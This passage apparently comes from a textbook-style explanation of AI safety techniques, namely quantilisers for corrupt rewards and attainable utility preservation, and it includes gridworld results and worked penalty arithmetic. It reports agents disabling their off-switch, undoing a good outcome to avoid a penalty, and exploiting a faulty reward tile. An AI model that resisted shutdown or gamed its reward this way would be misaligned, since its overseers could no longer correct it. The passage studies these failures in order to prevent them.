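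A quantiliser starts with a range of actions that are usually safe, such as those a careful person might take. It ranks them by its utility function and chooses one at random from the top of the ranking, for example the top tenth. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the range of actions to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Nobody needs to know which apple is rotten, because a random choice is very likely to be safe.

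Suppose the heap contains 1,000 apples, and a faulty utility function ranks the rotten one highest. A maximiser always picks it. An agent choosing at random picks it one time in 1,000, and a quantiliser that chooses at random from the top tenth picks it one time in 100. In general, choosing from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as choosing from the whole range, so it increases the expected harm at most tenfold.

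Everitt and colleagues adapted this idea to corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose at most q of n states are corrupt, and at least a share 1 − δ of the states reach the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most q/((1 − δ)n). Any other state above the threshold truly gives at least δ, so the agent's expected reward per step is at least

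δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)n)).

This guarantee is strongest when δ is 1 − √(q/n), which limits average regret to

1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

In the earlier example, two of the 100 states were corrupt, and the Bayesian agent lost 0.99 per step. For that example, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.86 and a maximum average regret of 0.26. An agent using this threshold chooses among the 15 states that show at least 0.86. If the one that shows 1 is really worth 0.01, the average true reward of the 15 is still about 0.86, so the agent loses about 0.14 per step on average.

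Choosing at random helps because the states with the highest observed rewards may be the corrupt ones. It wouldn't help if chance had decided which states were corrupt. It also matters whether the agent chooses at random among actions or among states. If one action leads to a good state and a hundred lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks actions at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt one. A quantiliser picks at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the good one.

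In the 2017 experiments, the researchers used grids of 25 tiles with one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9. One faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. The last column shows the reward an agent would get by choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the faulty tile.

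| Goal tiles | Ordinary learner | Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | Even choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantiliser did about as well as an even choice and far better than the ordinary learner. With one goal tile and a threshold of 0.8, it did little better than the ordinary learner and much worse than an even choice. The guarantee for that threshold requires at least five tiles that show 0.8 or more, and this map had only two.

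The averages also hide a risk. With two goal tiles, an agent that chooses evenly has a one-in-three chance of settling permanently on the faulty tile. That might be acceptable if the tile is worthless, but not if it is catastrophic. Repeated choices can greatly increase the risk. If a particular sequence of ten actions is dangerous, and the agent picks each action separately from the top tenth, that sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely.

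Quantilisation loses some utility even when the utility function is right, because the agent often picks an option below the best. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this loss might be modest in the boat race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so an agent willing to accept a score that much lower could choose from many ways of winning. In other settings, high rewards may be so rare that lowering the threshold admits mostly poor options. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the expected error and choose an acceptable level of risk, and an agent can't know how much utility to give up without doing both.

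### Attainable utility preservation

Another way to limit harm is to keep mistakes correctable. If designers notice that a factory robot has the wrong reward, they can change the reward, but this won't mend equipment the robot has already broken. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes penalizing an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. These goals don't have to include the right one. Broken equipment gets in the way of many goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a varied set of them will probably protect its ability to pursue the right one too.

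They call the method attainable utility preservation. For each extra goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value the agent could get if it took action a in state s and then did its best to pursue that goal. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing:

penalty = sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

The agent then maximises

reward − λ × penalty / scale,

where the scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, nothing), and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

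Suppose a robot has two extra goals, making widgets and keeping the floor clean, and could get 10 from each if it did nothing now. Breaking a machine would reduce what it could get from widgets to 2. The penalty is 8 and the scale is 20, so with λ at 0.67, the robot loses 0.67 × 8/20, or about 0.27, and won't break the machine to save time worth 0.1.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, because it can't pursue any goal after someone turns it off. If only losses counted, the agent could disable the switch without penalty, and its designers could no longer correct it.

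Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds, with 30 randomly generated extra goals. They compared an agent that planned nine steps ahead, a learner that looked only one step ahead, and an ordinary agent without a penalty. They also tested an earlier method, relative reachability, which penalises only reductions in the agent's ability to reach other states.

| Test | Planner with the penalty | One-step learner with the penalty | Relative reachability | Ordinary agent |
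| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the goal without trapping a crate in a corner | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Reach the goal without bumping into a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Leave the off-switch working | Passed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Rescue a vase without putting it back in danger | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Let a pallet reach a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

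Relative reachability failed the vase test because it compared each situation with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after rescuing it and collecting the reward, the agent put it back on the conveyor belt to avoid further penalties. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive. Another version compared each situation with the starting state, and the agent stopped the pallet because its movement counted as a change.

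The one-step learner disabled the off-switch because the benefit of staying on came later. Suppose the only extra goal gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step is worth 249. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1, even though the agent would lose nearly all of that value if it were turned off. The planner avoided this error by comparing outcomes over several steps.

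In the crate test, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. This supports the idea that many goals depend on the same conditions, at least in a small grid where the agent can observe everything that matters. An agent whose description of the world left out temperature would incur no penalty for overheating a room. The planner also had a perfect model of its world. The tests measured the agents' behaviour after training, so they don't show that an agent would be careful while it was still learning.

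The penalty can also prevent useful work. In four of the tests, reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the value of every extra goal to 0. The penalty then equaled the scale, so success was worth 1 − λ. With λ at 0.67, the agent still gained 0.33, but with λ above 1, it never finished the task. A designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but someone has to watch for side effects at every setting.

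The penalty also doesn't distinguish between good and bad changes. Suppose the factory robot has one chance to save a failing machine. If it does nothing, it could get 2 from making widgets and 10 from cleaning. If it repairs the machine, it could get 10 from either. The penalty is again 8, but the scale is only 12, so the robot loses 0.45 for the repair, compared with only 0.27 for breaking a working machine. Its designers would have to notice this and reward the repair by more than 0.45, because the penalty limits what the robot changes but doesn't reflect which changes they want.
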